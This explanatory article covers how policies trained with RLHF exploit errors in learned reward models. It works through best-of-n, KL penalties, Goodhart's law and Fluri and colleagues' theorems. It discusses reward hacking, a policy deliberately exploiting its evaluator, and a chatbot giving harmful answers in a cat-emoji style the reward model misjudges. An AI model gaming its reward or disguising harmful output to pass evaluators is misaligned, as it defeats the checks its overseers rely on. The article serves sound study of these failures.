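# How policies exploit extrapolation errors in learned reward models

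## What is a reward model, and why must it guess?

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In an Atari game, the reward is the score. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-scrambled egg, but most people can recognise one. So researchers collect human judgements of some behaviour, fit a model to them, and use the model to score the rest. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became famous through ChatGPT.

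The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Its behaviour has a true reward, which is the judgement people would give if asked, and a proxy reward, which is the number the reward model outputs. Training raises the proxy reward because it is the only one a computer can calculate millions of times. Developers hope the true reward will rise too.

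### The training loop

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a generic algorithm that alternates between learning the reward and training the policy. One round goes like this:

1. The policy produces behaviour, such as a stretch of game play or a set of answers to questions.
2. People judge a small sample of it.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores fit those judgements.
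4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it produces more of what the reward model scores highly.

Some projects repeat the round many times and others go through it once. The standard example for language is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy against it.

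A reward model scores the policy's behaviour because a person can rarely score all of it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that a policy can need weeks of continuous play to learn a single Atari game, which is too much for anyone to grade. The paper sees another advantage in separating what the policy should achieve, which the reward model learns, from how to achieve it, which the policy learns, since an engineer can then inspect one without the other.

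In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies on Atari games and simulated robots while hiding the real score from them. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds per pair. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. With 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, the policies matched ordinary training on some games and fell well short on others. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task that had no existing score, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, so using fewer labels would have saved little money.

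People judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest without any human check.

### Trajectories and responses

A policy in a game or a robot takes an action in one state, meaning the situation at one moment, then reaches a new state and acts again. The full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the contractors watched clips of trajectories. The reward model of Christiano and colleagues gave a number to each step, and the sum over a clip had to account for the contractor's choice. The contractors judged whole clips, so their choices didn't show which moment within a clip deserved the credit.

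A language model fits this scheme in two ways. In the usual one, which Lambert describes, the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, after which the model receives one number as its reward and the episode ends. Researchers call a one-step problem like this a bandit. But a language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token can equally count as an action, with the prompt and the text so far as the state.

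The two descriptions are equivalent. If a response has three tokens and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole response, treated as a single action, has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the reward arrives after the last token and is not discounted, the total reward over the sequence equals the response's score. The token view is convenient for building training algorithms, while the single-action view makes most of the theory shorter.

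With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, most of them gibberish. A few hundred thousand human judgements cover only a tiny fraction of these responses.

### Two ways to fit the model

For language, engineers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict text from a huge corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes how they replace the model's output layer with a "head" that produces a single number. Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly these numbers fit people's judgments. The form of the loss depends on what people were asked to do.

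Suppose they gave relative feedback, meaning that they said which of two responses was better. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training will push the two scores together or swap their order. To correct for careless raters, Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters chose at random one time in ten, however large the gap in quality.

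Absolute feedback is a grade for a single response, and a reward model can be trained on it with squared error. If a person gives a response 7 out of 10 and the model predicts 5, the loss is (7 − 5)² = 4. A prediction of 6.5 gives a loss of 0.25. Christiano and colleagues also tried this, using the game's true score over a clip in place of a human grade. Grades constrain the score of each response, whereas comparisons constrain the difference between two scores. A later section covers what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined.

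### How far the policy moves

The policy starts from somewhere, usually a language model that can already follow instructions. This starting point is the reference policy. During training engineers subtract a penalty from the proxy reward that grows as the policy drifts away from it:

$$\text{average proxy reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference policy})$$

A large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one gives it more freedom to chase reward.

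KL divergence measures how far the new policy has drifted from the old one. For each response drawn from the new policy, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws. It is measured in nats and is zero when the policies are identical. If the old policy split its probability evenly between two responses and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

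A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. This also shifts the distribution of responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) cite an upper limit on the shift of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64. Much of the research on reward models uses best-of-n because it is simple and its drift is easy to bound.

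### Where the rated data run out

Engineers test a reward model by holding back some of the human judgements and checking its predictions against them. This measures in-distribution error, the error on behaviour like the rated sample. It gives almost no information about out-of-distribution error, the error on behaviour unlike that sample. A policy's exposure to out-of-distribution error depends on coverage, which is how probable the policy's behaviour is under the distribution of the rated data.

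A toy case shows why the data cannot determine what to reward. Suppose a reward model scores each response using only a weighted sum of its length and accuracy, and in every rated pair the better response was one unit longer and one unit more accurate.

| Weight on length | Weight on accuracy | Score gap in each rated pair | Score gap for a response 5 units longer and 1 unit less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
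| 2 | 0 | 2 | +10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All three models have the same loss, 0.13, on every rated pair, but their scores for a long, wrong answer differ even in sign. Neither held-out pairs of the same kind nor ten thousand more such judgements would distinguish the models. A single comparison of a long, wrong answer with a short, right one would help a great deal. Training on grades with squared error has the same problem if length and accuracy rise together in the graded responses.

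The architecture and the training method partly determine which row the model learns. A model that adds up weighted features extrapolates in a straight line beyond its data, and the common practice of penalizing large weights happens to produce the middle row. Real models can fit the same data in more ways than the toy can because they have more features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for a language model with seven billion parameters.

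A reward model's guesses depend partly on chance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen language model and one set of training data, with only their heads trained separately. The average variance of their scores for the same response was above 4 on each of four test sets. The difference between two responses' scores also varied from model to model, so constant offsets between the models don't fully explain the variation.

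Pretraining supplies a great deal of the rest. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text, and turned each into five reward models. On held-back comparisons of summaries, the 25 largest models performed almost equally well, with a mean accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. A different pick need not be a bad one, since the 16 summaries can be close in quality. But models from other seeds also gave the winning responses clearly lower scores than the model that had picked them, and larger models did not close this gap. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, a term from *Underspecification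 Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which similarly found that language models differing only by seed relied on stereotypes to different degrees.

Changing the base model should affect a reward model more than changing the seed does. One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the base models' word probabilities. They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing, and it took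 roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. For a third base model, Qwen, even that many were not enough. One-word answers like these presumably make up very little of any preference dataset, and where there is little preference data, the base model's tendencies still affect the scores. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a milder, related effect, a slight but statistically significant tendency for reward models to favour text from their own base model.

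A reward model's accuracy may fall only modestly on inputs unlike its training data. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% on prompts translated into other languages, and to 65.7% on responses with some words swapped at random. But that experiment did not search for the model's mistakes, as training a policy does, so the errors matter much more during training.

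### Reward models in 2026

RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a product. Lambert says it is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. For mathematics and code, developers prefer to check the answer against a known solution or run tests, which leaves much less to guess. Reward models have also changed form. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts current ones into scalar models, which output only a number; generative models, which write a critique before they score; and models that grade against a rubric, a written checklist of what a good response must contain. Developers use reward models both to train policies and to choose among finished responses.

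The checklist version is increasingly used for open-ended tasks, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a language model marks each criterion from 0 to 4, the marks are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their weighted mean. A report with full marks on a criterion of weight 3 and half marks on one of weight 1 earns (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy network itself now acts as the judge on tasks that are hard to verify, using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations.

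A checklist, or rubric, makes the standard visible, but a person or model has to write it. Zhang and colleagues tested judges on 1,147 comparisons chosen to mislead them with surface polish or faulty reasoning. Judges that wrote their own rubrics reached about 58% accuracy, and human-written rubrics added about 27 percentage points, so much of the guessing had moved into the choice of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the policy learns to satisfy the rubric as the judge applies it, even if the rubric's author intended something else. In its experiments, strong judges given the rubric preferred the policy after training, but strong judges without it preferred the policy from before training.

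## Why does searching for high reward make the errors worse?

A reward model's test error is an average over a fixed set of held-out rated responses. Each kind of response counts in proportion to how often it occurs in that set, so a large error on a very rare kind barely changes the average. Training a policy against the reward model changes how often each kind occurs among the responses being scored, because the policy now generates them.

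### The selection argument

For any policy, if we average over the policy's own responses,

$$\text{average proxy reward} = \text{average true reward} + \text{average overestimate}$$

The learned reward is the sum of the true reward and the reward model's error. Training raises this sum, and it can do so by increasing either term. The training algorithm receives only the total, so it reinforces a response that gets a score of 8 by mistake as strongly as one that deserves it.

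Overestimates and underestimates therefore have different effects. If the reward model scores a kind of response too high, training makes that kind more common, and the policy's output fills with bad responses. If the reward model scores a good kind of response too low, training makes it rarer until the policy stops producing it, so users never see it. Nobody discovers either mistake unless people rate new responses during training.

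Each update also moves the policy's responses further from the reward model's training data, which consists of rated responses from earlier policies. More of the new responses are unlike any that people have rated, so their scores depend on extrapolation and the errors tend to be larger. The next update then searches for high reward among those scores.

### A model that errs once in a thousand responses

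Suppose the true reward of a policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The reward model scores 99.9% of responses exactly right. The other 0.1% have a true reward of −2, lower than about 98% of ordinary responses, but the model scores them 8. Its mean absolute error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, and it ranks two random responses correctly 99.8% of the time.

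Now use this model for best-of-n. An ordinary response scores above 8 less than once in a quadrillion draws, so if the n draws include a flawed response, a flawed response wins. The chance that they include none is $0.999^n$. In that case the user gets the best of n ordinary responses, whose expected true reward we can call $m_n$. Altogether,

$$\text{expected true reward} = 0.999^n \, m_n + (1 - 0.999^n)(-2)$$

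The values of $m_n$ come from statistical tables. They grow slowly and never exceed $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical bound to analyse best-of-n. For n = 1,000, the bound is 3.72 and the actual value is 3.24. For n = 100, the formula gives 0.905 × 2.51 − 0.095 × 2 = 2.08.

| n | Chance of no flawed response | Expected best of n ordinary responses | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
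|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 3.24 | 6.25 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 3.85 | 8.00 | −2.00 |

True reward peaks at about 2.09, near n = 80. Beyond that, extra draws raise $m_n$ only slightly, while the risk of drawing a flawed response keeps growing. Proxy reward rises throughout, so the decline isn't visible from the proxy score alone. At n = 1,000, the average error on the winning responses is 6.3, more than 600 times the test error, although the reward model hasn't changed.

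Searching for high reward does less harm when the model underrates rare responses than when it overrates them. Suppose the rare responses are truly worth 8 and the model scores them −2. The test error is still 0.01. Best-of-1,000 now yields a true reward of about 3.24, because the underrated responses are never selected. That is about 3 points less than the 6.25 a perfect model would have yielded, but still much better than an average response.

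Training the policy step by step does similar damage. In a simplified version, each update multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{0.25 \times \text{score}}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A score of 8 multiplies a response's probability by about 7.4 before rescaling. Over four updates, the flawed share of the policy's output grows from 0.1% to 0.7%, 4.6%, 23% and 64%. Average true reward starts at about 0, rises to 0.23 and 0.38, then falls to 0.11 and −0.93. After the second update, a fresh sample of 1,000 responses would contain about 46 flawed ones, compared with one before training, so rating that sample would expose a flaw that the original test could easily have missed.

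### A model that is slightly wrong about everything

A different reward model adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to every score. The noise is independent of the response's quality. This model looks far worse in testing. Its mean absolute error is 0.8, eighty times that of the model with the rare flaw, and it picks the better of two responses only 75% of the time.

Yet best-of-1,000 works much better with it. Its scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of √2, which makes the expected highest score √2 × 3.24 = 4.58. For the true reward behind a given score, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a regression formula. With $X$ for true reward, $Z$ for noise, $S = X + Z$ for the score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ for means and variances,

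$$\text{expected true reward at score } S = \mu_X + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2} \, (S - \mu_X - \mu_Z)$$

This is exact when $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normal. Here both means are zero and the fraction is one half, so a predicted reward of 4.58 corresponds to an expected true reward of 2.29. That is less than the 3.24 that selecting with a perfect model would give, but much more than a single draw would give on average. Raising n to 10,000 increases the expected true reward to 2.7.

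Arbuzov (2026) derives the same gap in a different way in *Decision System Engineering*. His formula for the winner's expected overestimate is $\sqrt{V(1-\lambda)}\, m_n$, where $V$ is the variance of the error and $\lambda$ is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality. With $V = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $m_n = 3.24$, the overestimate is 0.71 × 3.24 = 2.29.

If the regression formula's assumptions hold, true reward always rises with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues point out that true reward eventually fell in their experiments, so the proxy's errors must have included something other than well-behaved independent noise.

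The comparison should make us wary of ranking reward models by average accuracy. A model that gets 75% of comparisons right gave 2.3 at n = 1,000, while one that gets 99.8% right gave −0.07. Correlations have the same weakness. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) proves that a correlation of 0.9 between an evaluator's scores and real outcomes guarantees nothing, in the worst case, about the option the evaluator picks from fifteen or more.

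### Which errors reach the top

The two models differ in how large their errors get and which responses have them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that further optimisation can become useless or even harmful if the errors have a long tail, meaning that very large ones are uncommon but far more frequent than under a bell curve.

Large overestimates do the most damage when the overrated behaviour is bad. If the flawed responses in the rare-flaw model were worth 0, the same as an average ordinary response, best-of-10,000 would deliver about 0 and the search would achieve nothing. But they are worth −2, so searching leaves the user worse off than taking the first response.

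In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study this kind of dependence between error and true reward. If the two are jointly normal and true reward varies more than the error does, true reward keeps rising as the score rises, whatever the correlation between them. In their long-tailed example, low true reward makes large overestimates more likely, and selecting ever higher scores drives true reward to its minimum. Even in the harmless normal case, the correlation between score and true reward approaches zero among the very highest scores, so a developer who found no correlation there could not conclude that searching had done harm.

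A reward model doesn't need a spike at 8 to go wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers and treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n helps at first and fails later. The top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at roughly

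$$n^{*} = e^{g^2/2}, \quad \text{where } g = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

This is about 260 when the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones. If we raise the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.5, it falls to about 7.

Pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, determines whether picking the higher-scoring of two answers is better than drawing one. It is better exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong answer more than half the time. When the number of draws, n, is large, the outcome depends on the extreme scores, which pairwise accuracy hardly reflects. Yano and colleagues scored large sets of answers to mathematics and programming problems with six highly ranked reward models. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had the larger variance. This is consistent with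 wrong answers getting the highest scores at large n, though a larger variance doesn't prove that they do.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

Economists call a related problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The law is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which Gao and colleagues then applied to reward models.

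**Regressional** Goodhart occurs with the noisy model. Selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's score is higher than its quality warrants. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The rare-flaw model is an example of **extremal** Goodhart, in which the relationship between score and quality holds for typical responses but breaks down at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The learned relationship may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the true relationship may change past some point, as in our example, where the score equals the true reward everywhere except at 8, where it is 10 too high. Gao and colleagues describe a case in which longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and keeps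 favouring it well past the point where extra length helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

**Causal** Goodhart arises when the policy changes a feature that correlates with quality without causing it. Suppose good answers are longer because they contain more information. Picking the longest of ten existing answers may then still help, but training a policy to write longer answers might just produce padding. In the noisy model, this can happen if $Z$ is padding that the policy can add at will. Best-of-n can't change the $Z$ of the answers it chooses from, and half of the winner's score is real quality. A policy that learns to pad can keep raising $Z$ without changing $X$.

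**Adversarial** Goodhart requires another agent that has its own goals and deliberately exploits the measure. In the rare-flaw example, best-of-n finds flawed responses by luck and needs about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding one. A policy that can work out where the flaw lies, and has some reason to use it, could produce a flawed response on the first draw. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that the trends they measured might not hold for models that could.

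### Parallels in other fields

In decision analysis, an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the maximum favours estimates that happen to be too high. A correction to the paper's simulations (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the size of the effect for three options. If all three are equally good, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, these figures are 0.07 and 98%.

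The same problem occurs in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. Arbuzov considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them, one of whom knows its exact value. If everyone bids their estimate, the accurate bidder wins only when the other nine all guess low, which happens once in 512 auctions. Similarly, in a search for high reward, accurately scored responses have to outscore overrated ones.

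Even a single option can be overestimated if people act on it only when it measures well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that measure well. Suppose a change makes performance one unit worse and the measurement has noise with a standard deviation of one unit. Changes like this that measure as better than before will appear, on average, to improve performance by about half a unit.

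The selection effect also occurs with reward models, but the remedies for it mostly don't work there. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards what the analyst expected beforehand. If every score is equally noisy, this shrinks them all by the same factor, which corrects the forecast from 4.6 to 2.3 but leaves the winner unchanged. To change the winner, we would need to know which scores are less reliable. Measuring again also helps when each measurement has new noise, but a reward model normally gives the same response the same score, with the same error, every time.

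Adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network misjudges them, are a closer parallel. A network can classify ordinary photographs very accurately and still misclassify one after a few carefully chosen changes to its pixels. Leike and colleagues list this vulnerability among the known problems of machine learning that bear on reward modelling, although they don't think it rules out learning what users intend. As with a reward model, accuracy on ordinary inputs is little evidence of accuracy on inputs found by a search. An attacker usually looks for a mistake and can often calculate which small change would cause one, whereas a policy usually learns from the scores of responses it has already written and finds mistakes only because they score well. The policy also isn't limited to small changes, so it can end up far from any normal response.

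The most closely related setting is offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from a fixed log of past behaviour. Many such algorithms learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward after each action. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call unrealistic values for actions missing from the log "extrapolation error". They tested a standard algorithm on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two policies learned at the same time from identical data, but only one controlled the robot and generated the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the log held a million steps of expert behaviour, but the new policy soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, because the value function overrated them.

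Fujimoto and colleagues explain that extrapolated estimates need not be too high on average, but taking the maximum makes the overestimates persist. A policy that learns while controlling a robot can correct them, because it tries the overrated action and receives a poor reward, which lowers the estimate. This correction never happens when a policy learns only from a log. Training against a frozen reward model has the same problem, since nobody rates the new responses, however many the policy writes.

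The problem is worse in the robot case because the algorithm fits each value to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action, so an overestimate in one situation spreads to the situations that lead to it. A frozen reward model's errors stay the same size, and only the policy's exposure to them grows. To reduce the overestimates, Fujimoto and colleagues restricted the policy to actions resembling those in the log, which is similar in purpose to the KL penalty that developers use with language models.

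### When search is harmless

Searching is safe if errors are small everywhere. Suppose no score is off by more than 0.01. The winner could be overrated by 0.01 and the best available response underrated by 0.01, so the winner is at most 0.02 worse than the best available response, however large n is. This argument needs a limit on the largest error, which a small average error doesn't provide. The rare-flaw model, for example, has an average error of 0.01 but a largest error of 10. The next section discusses what a small average error can guarantee.

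Some large errors do no harm either. If the flawed responses were truly worth 4 instead of −2, the model would still overrate them by 4 points, but searching for them would be worthwhile. Errors matter when they rank worse behaviour above better behaviour, so they matter less when the good options are much better than the rest, as in Smith and Winkler's simulations.

Finally, the search may be unlikely to find the overrated behaviour. With n = 10, the rare-flaw model picks a flawed response about 1% of the time, and the user still gets nearly all of the benefit of a perfect model. If only one response in a billion were flawed, even best-of-1,000 would pick one for only about one prompt in a million, because best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was before. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. It can reach a response that the original policy would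 almost never have written, if there are intermediate responses leading to it that each score a little higher than the last.

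## Does a low test error guarantee a good policy?

Training a policy to seek high reward is safe if the reward model's largest error is small, but a test measures only the average error on behaviour similar to the rated sample. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025), shows that for realistic data, a small average error almost never guarantees a good policy.

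### Safe and unsafe data

A policy's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible policy. Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, so it runs from 0 to 1. If the best policy averages 9 points and the worst averages 1, a policy that averages 7 has a regret of (9 − 7)/(9 − 1) = 0.25. They measure the reward model's error as a fraction of the range of true rewards and average it over the data distribution, which is the probability of each action in each situation in the rated data. This average is exact, so it has no sampling error.

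Given a tolerable error ε and a tolerable regret L, a data distribution is safe if every policy that is optimal for any reward model with an average error of at most ε on that distribution has regret below L. A single reward model that violates this condition makes the distribution unsafe, even if no training run would ever produce it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and L = 0.5. The policy fails if the reward model scores a mediocre or bad response at least as high as the good one, because the policy may then always pick the worse response.

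| Response | True reward | Cheapest error that causes a failure | Share of the data needed for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | Scoring it 0.5 too low | More than 2ε |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | Scoring it 0.5 too high | More than 2ε |
| Bad | 0 | Scoring it 1 too high | More than ε |

If ε is 0.1, the data are safe when they contain more than 20% good, 20% mediocre and 10% bad responses. The mediocre response needs more coverage than the bad one because a smaller error is enough to rank it first. The three minimum shares add up to 5ε, so if ε is 0.2 or more, no mixture of the three responses is safe.

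Fluri and colleagues prove that, for training without a penalty on drift, a set of linear inequalities like those in the table separates safe data distributions from unsafe ones in any problem with finitely many situations and actions. But the coefficients depend on the true reward, which is unknown when a reward model is needed.

### The error that full coverage requires

Any data distribution that gives every action in every situation a nonzero probability is safe for a small enough ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the reward model has to approach the true reward everywhere, and eventually the two have the same optimal policies.

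With one prompt, any average error ε below $p_{\min} \times L$ is safe if every response has probability at least $p_{\min}$ in the data. To mislead the policy, the reward model's errors must close a gap of at least L between the best response and a worse one, so the errors on those two responses must add up to at least L. Since each response has probability at least $p_{\min}$, these errors contribute at least $p_{\min} \times L$ to the average.

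For problems with many steps, Fluri and colleagues prove that the data are safe if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{\text{range of } J}{\text{range of } R} \cdot p_{\min} \cdot L$$

Here $R$ is the true reward for one step and $J$ is a policy's expected total reward, with each later step counting γ times as much as the one before. The range of $J$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the range of $R$, so the factors before $p_{\min}$ are at most $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If the rarest action has a probability of one in a million and we tolerate a regret of 0.1, then ε must be below 0.71 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1, or about 7 × 10⁻⁸. A better proof could raise this limit by at most a factor of √2.

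No developer could confirm an error that small. InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. In that many randomly drawn ratings, a response with a probability of one in a million would be missing about 97% of the time. Some responses are far less likely than that. There are $10^{500}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-500}$ or less, which lowers the bound on ε to about $7 \times 10^{-502}$.

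### Bad behaviour that the data barely cover

In practice, the error ε is whatever the training run achieves, perhaps 1% of the reward range. For that fixed ε, the data are unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and its behavior makes up less than a fraction ε of the data.

The proof constructs a reward model that gives this policy's behaviour the highest possible reward and is exactly right about everything else. The error on that behaviour is at most the full reward range, and the behaviour makes up less than ε of the data, so the average error stays below ε. The bad policy earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal under this reward model. The rare-flaw model of the previous section has the same structure.

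Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Raters penalise helpful answers to such questions and reward refusals. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, for example in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain hardly any harmful answers in the emoji style, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no effect on its average error. A policy trained to maximise that reward could then learn to give harmful answers in this style.

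Even if the developer adds harmful cat answers to the data, every possible data distribution is unsafe when there are at least 1/ε policies with regret of at least L and no two of them share any behaviour. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 1, so at least one policy has a share of ε or less, and the construction works for that one. With an error of 1%, a hundred styles of harmful answer are enough, provided that a chatbot answering in any one of them would have high regret. A hundred is not many, since anyone can invent a new cipher or text substitution. Reducing the error to 0.1% only raises the number to a thousand.

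### Adding a penalty for drift

These results apply when the policy maximises the learned reward alone, without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues also prove a version of each result with such a penalty.

If the data cover everything, and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward minus the penalty, then for a small enough ε the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. Its regret may still be high, so this does not guarantee a good policy.

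In the negative version, the data are unsafe if the behaviour of some worst possible policy makes up at most ε/(1 + C) of the data, where the constant C depends on the problem, the penalty and L. This share has to be smaller than before because the reward model must overrate the bad behaviour by enough to outweigh the penalty, and the average error stays low only if behaviour with a larger error is rarer. If C were 99, an ε of 1% would require a share of at most 0.01%.

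A third result covers RLHF for language models, where the reward model learns from comparisons between the reference policy's own responses and training uses a KL penalty. It assumes that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability and, for every prompt, gives a sufficiently low probability to at least one sufficiently bad response. A response is sufficiently bad if its true reward is below a cut-off that depends on L. For example, if true rewards for a prompt run from 0 to 10 and L is 0.9, the cut-off is 1. Then some reward model predicts the comparisons to within ε, but the policy that is optimal for it under the KL penalty has regret of at least L.

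An example shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose one response in a million is worth 0 and all the others are worth 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\text{score}/0.1}$ and rescales. If the reward model scores the bad response just 1.84 points above the rest, that response makes up about 99% of the output. It appears in only about two of every million pairs, so the mistake raises the average comparison loss by about 0.000002, which is too little to notice in a test.

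Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet the theorem's conditions because they put almost all their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

### How much does the worst case matter?

The theorems prove that a bad reward model with low error exists, but they don't establish how often training produces one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this. Deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and they call their results "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. They argue that systems capable of real harm should still come with some minimal guarantee.

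A reward model starts from a language model trained on a great deal of text, so it may well recognise a harmful answer despite the cat emojis. In the earlier survey experiment, accuracy fell by only two points on translated prompts, which suggests that some judgements carry over to new styles. However, the almost equally accurate reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues often disagreed about summaries, so chance affects which low-error model a developer gets. Disagreement about summaries is still a much milder failure than rewarding bomb recipes, and the theorems should not be read as a forecast.

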